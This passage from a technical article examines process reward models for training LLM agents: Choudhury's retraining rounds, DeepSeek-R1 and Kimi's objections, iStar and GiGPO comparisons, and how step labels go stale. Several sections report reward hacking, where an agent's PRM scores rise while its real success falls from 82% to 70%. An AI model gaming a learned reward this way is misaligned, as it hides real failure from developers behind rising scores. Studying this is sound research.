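The policy alone improved most in the second round, and most of that gain came within the first 150 training steps. Choudhury suggests that the second PRM gave better guidance because it had learned from more successful episodes. The third round added only three solved tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. He attributes the plateau to the model's limited capacity.

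The best-of-16 results suggest that a PRM can still be useful after one round. The first two rows use the same PRM, trained on episodes from the SFT policy. It raised that policy's success rate by only 3 points, but the next policy's by 10. The newer policy probably proposed better actions for the PRM to choose from, enough to outweigh any loss in the PRM's accuracy.

Choudhury compares these agents with prompted models and with other versions of his own method. He does not include matched runs with copied, max-backup or bootstrapped labels, or with the outcome reward alone. So the results show that averaged returns can improve an agent over several rounds, but not whether another label would have worked better.

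### Higher scores and fewer successes

In one of Choudhury's runs, using a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts raised the agent's success rate to 82% after 400 training steps but then lowered it to 70%, while the average PRM score on validation data kept rising.

The paper considers two possible causes of the decline. Either the policy may have drifted too far from the PRM's data, or the PRM may have had too little data. Since the penalty already limits drift, the paper focuses on the amount of data and proposes comparing 10,000 rollouts with 70,000. But it describes the decline only for the smaller dataset and doesn't plot the two cases together. It also reports the main results inconsistently. The setup gives 10,000 rollouts per round, but a later comparison attributes the same first-round score of 73.9% to 70,000. More rollouts should reduce a PRM's errors, but the paper doesn't establish how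 many an agent needs.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem with an ensemble, a group of PRMs trained on different parts of the data. If the policy were exploiting the quirks of one PRM, the others might give different scores. But the scores from all the PRMs kept rising, probably because every part of the data came from the old policy and so lacked examples of actions that only the new policy takes often.

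The reliable test is to measure success in the environment. Choudhury calls this difficult to scale, but it takes relatively few turns in ALFWorld. At about 13 actions per task, testing an agent on 134 tasks takes about 1,700 turns, roughly 1% of the turns needed to collect 10,000 training episodes. A fall from 82% to 70% would mean about 16 more failed tasks. Testing takes longer in environments with slow tools or hundreds of turns per episode, and it requires a trustworthy outcome reward.

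### Retraining, shaping and exploration

In each round, success rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the PRM beyond its training data. The main remedy was to train a new PRM on episodes from the latest policy, which allowed further improvement. The new PRM may not account for all of that improvement, because each new policy also started from a better model and Choudhury ran no control that continued with the old PRM.

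The shaping described earlier, which used a reference policy's advantage and took success to 82.0%, is also less prone to ageing. The advantage values don't go out of date because the reference policy never changes, but they may become less useful once the agent can do things that the reference policy can't.

Two further experiments kept the original PRM and the SFT policy but changed the states or responses used in training:

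- **Resets to expert states.** Half of the states in policy training came from an expert agent that solved 91.0% of tasks, and half came from the SFT policy's own episodes. Success peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% in the ordinary first round.
- **Prompted exploration.** During training, an extra instruction asked the agent to form a strategy, such as a hypothesis about where an object might be, and then act on it. The agent still trained on its responses under the original prompt. Success peaked at 84%.

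The result for expert states is surprising because the PRM was trained on data from the SFT policy, which would have included few such states. Practice in promising states seems to have helped the policy more than the PRM's limited training on them hurt it. Both experiments therefore suggest that a lack of good states and candidate actions limited the first round. They don't test whether these changes would also prevent the later decline from 82% to 70%.

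Choudhury's InversePRM handles ageing differently. It uses expert demonstrations instead of outcome rewards, and trains a PRM to distinguish the expert's steps from those of all the agent's earlier versions. The training signal for a step is the difference between its score and the discounted score of the next action, $Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$. Before each round, the latest policy chooses every next action $a'$ again, even in old episodes, so the PRM can learn to estimate the new policy's values from old data. With 10,000 demonstrations, the agent reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two.

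### The objections of DeepSeek and Kimi

Two influential reports on reasoning models, both from January 2025, describe successful reinforcement learning without process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the company DeepSeek-AI, gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
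3. A PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training.

DeepSeek-AI found PRMs useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that they helped large-scale reinforcement learning too little to justify the extra computation. The company says its failures don't prove that the approach can't work. It doesn't report scores for its PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to succeeding.

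DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without supervised fine-tuning, instead got its rewards from simple rules that check the final answer and its format. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, also trained a strong reasoning model without value functions or PRMs. They present the omission as a deliberate simplification, although *QLASS* cites their report as evidence of a failure with process rewards. Their argument concerns value functions. If one possible next step leads directly to the answer and another contains an error, an accurate value function gives the faulty step a negative advantage, so training discourages it. But a model that takes the faulty step, notices the error and still reaches the right answer has practised recovering.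 Rewarding only the final answer reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery.

This argument is weaker for an agent. In the shop example, opening the leather pair has an advantage of −0.25 and going back has an advantage of +0.6, so step values reward the recovery too. They also discourage the mistake, which an agent with limited turns should avoid. The agent may then get less practice at recovering, but exploration can provide some.

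DeepSeek-AI's first two reasons also apply less to the PRMs discussed here. An agent's turn is a natural step, and a label based on outcomes measures expected reward, so nobody has to judge whether the step is correct. The third reason applies fully. Choudhury observed reward hacking in an agent, and his main remedy is the retraining that DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid.

### Whether agents need step-level signals

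*QLASS* argues that agents need step-level signals because they get stuck in loops, like the agent that kept opening and closing the fridge. But that agent had learned only by imitation, so the example doesn't show that it would still get stuck after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. A step limit or a discount factor also penalises wasted turns without a PRM.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the main results of *QLASS* come from guided search, for which DeepSeek-AI also found PRMs useful. The self-training experiment in *QLASS* covers only one round, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent trains against the same PRM for a long time.

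Choudhury makes a different argument, based on the difficulty of gathering experience. A program can check millions of mathematical answers quickly, but each agent episode requires many exchanges with an environment. A PRM lets the agent practise on recorded states without new episodes. This could justify the resources a PRM needs when the environment is slow, though a fair test would have to include an agent trained on outcome rewards alone with the same total resources.

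The strongest later evidence for a trained PRM is iStar's gain over plain RLOO in WebShop. Liu and colleagues argue that training the PRM on the agent's current episodes keeps the two models' data roughly consistent, so the step rewards stay calibrated to the agent's current behaviour. This requires training a second 7-billion-parameter model alongside the agent.

GiGPO assigns credit to steps without a PRM. In the same experiments, its success rate on WebShop was 84.1%, compared with 86.5% for iStar. iStar's lead there is uncertain because GiGPO's results had a spread of 3.9 points over three runs. In VisualSokoban, iStar was clearly ahead, at 91.7% to 85.9%. Step-level signals therefore seem to help agents, but agents can get much of the benefit by comparing ordinary episodes. The reported results are each method's best validation score, so they wouldn't reveal a later decline like the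 one Choudhury found.

Keeping the outcome reward in the policy update may limit hacking. Both iStar and GiGPO do so, whereas Choudhury's policy update uses only PRM scores. But the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse in the GRPO experiments on mathematics described earlier. Optimising against any learned scorer carries a risk of hacking, whether it scores steps or whole responses. DeepSeek-AI found that its preference-based reward model, which scored complete responses, could lead to hacking, so the company used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

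Another possible remedy is to change how step rewards combine. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, researchers have identified the summing of step rewards as a primary cause of PRM hacking. Their alternative defines a step's value as the minimum of all future step rewards:

$$V_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_T)$$

Extra steps then can never raise the total. This substantially reduced reward hacking in mathematics, but it fits agents less well because a single wasted click would lower the value of every earlier step, even if the agent corrected it at once.

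The cost of training a PRM remains an obstacle in noisy environments, where step scores might help most. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) argues that a PRM would be useful when unreliable tools make outcomes hard to interpret, but calls the human labelling needed to train one online prohibitive. It suggests using implicit PRMs or a language model as judge instead. The progress advantage of Oh and colleagues does not require training a PRM, but it has not been tested as a training reward.

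### How quickly each label ages

The labelling schemes differ in what goes out of date and in what it takes to refresh them:

| Label | Why it ages | What a refresh requires |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated outcome | The policy now makes different choices after the step | New complete episodes |
| Average over continuations | The same change in later choices | New continuations from restored states |
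| Max-backup Q | The agent may find better routes | New trees |
| Critic's estimate | Later choices change, and the critic's own estimates lag behind | New episodes and an updated critic |

Suppose again that training raises A's success rate from 25% to 70%, while B still averages 0.6. Copied and averaged labels estimate the same quantity, so the old labels of both kinds are equally wrong. New episodes correct the copied labels with little effort, but only if they replace the old data. If half the episodes come from each version of the agent, A's mean label is 0.475, and the PRM still scores B higher. GRPO avoids this kind of ageing because it uses each batch for one round of updates and then collects another.

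Averages from sampled continuations take much more computation to refresh, which makes it tempting to keep using old ones. IPR has a similar problem because its scorer is frozen, so even new labels describe the original agent. Choudhury's averages are less likely to become outdated because he can recompute them from the complete episodes that each round already produces.

A max-backup label is least likely to go out of date in a deterministic environment. If one continuation from A earned a reward of 1, the same actions will earn it again, however the agent changes. The undiscounted label for A was 1 from the start, far above the original agent's 25% chance of success but closer to the improved agent's 70%. Later exploration can only raise such a label, by finding a better route. In a random environment, an old success may have been luck, and a better policy won't necessarily repeat it.

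The PRM trained on these labels still ages, because the improved agent reaches states that the old trees don't contain. Building new trees every round would take a lot of compute. *QLASS* builds its trees once, from the original fine-tuned agent, and doesn't test them over several rounds.

A critic can update from ordinary episodes, but its labels partly repeat its old estimates. Take Xi's $\lambda = 0.95$, and suppose the episode lasts ten more steps after A. The new outcome then has a weight of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ in A's label. If the critic still values all the later states at 0.25, the expected label after A's improvement is

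$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.52$$

This is still below B's 0.6. If the critic learns the new value for all these states, the next batch gives A a label of about 0.63, and A correctly ranks above B. A smaller $\lambda$ would lengthen the delay. Q-Evolve, by Zhang and colleagues, limits the other problem with drift, unfamiliar states and actions, by updating the policy only on data that the critic has just labelled.
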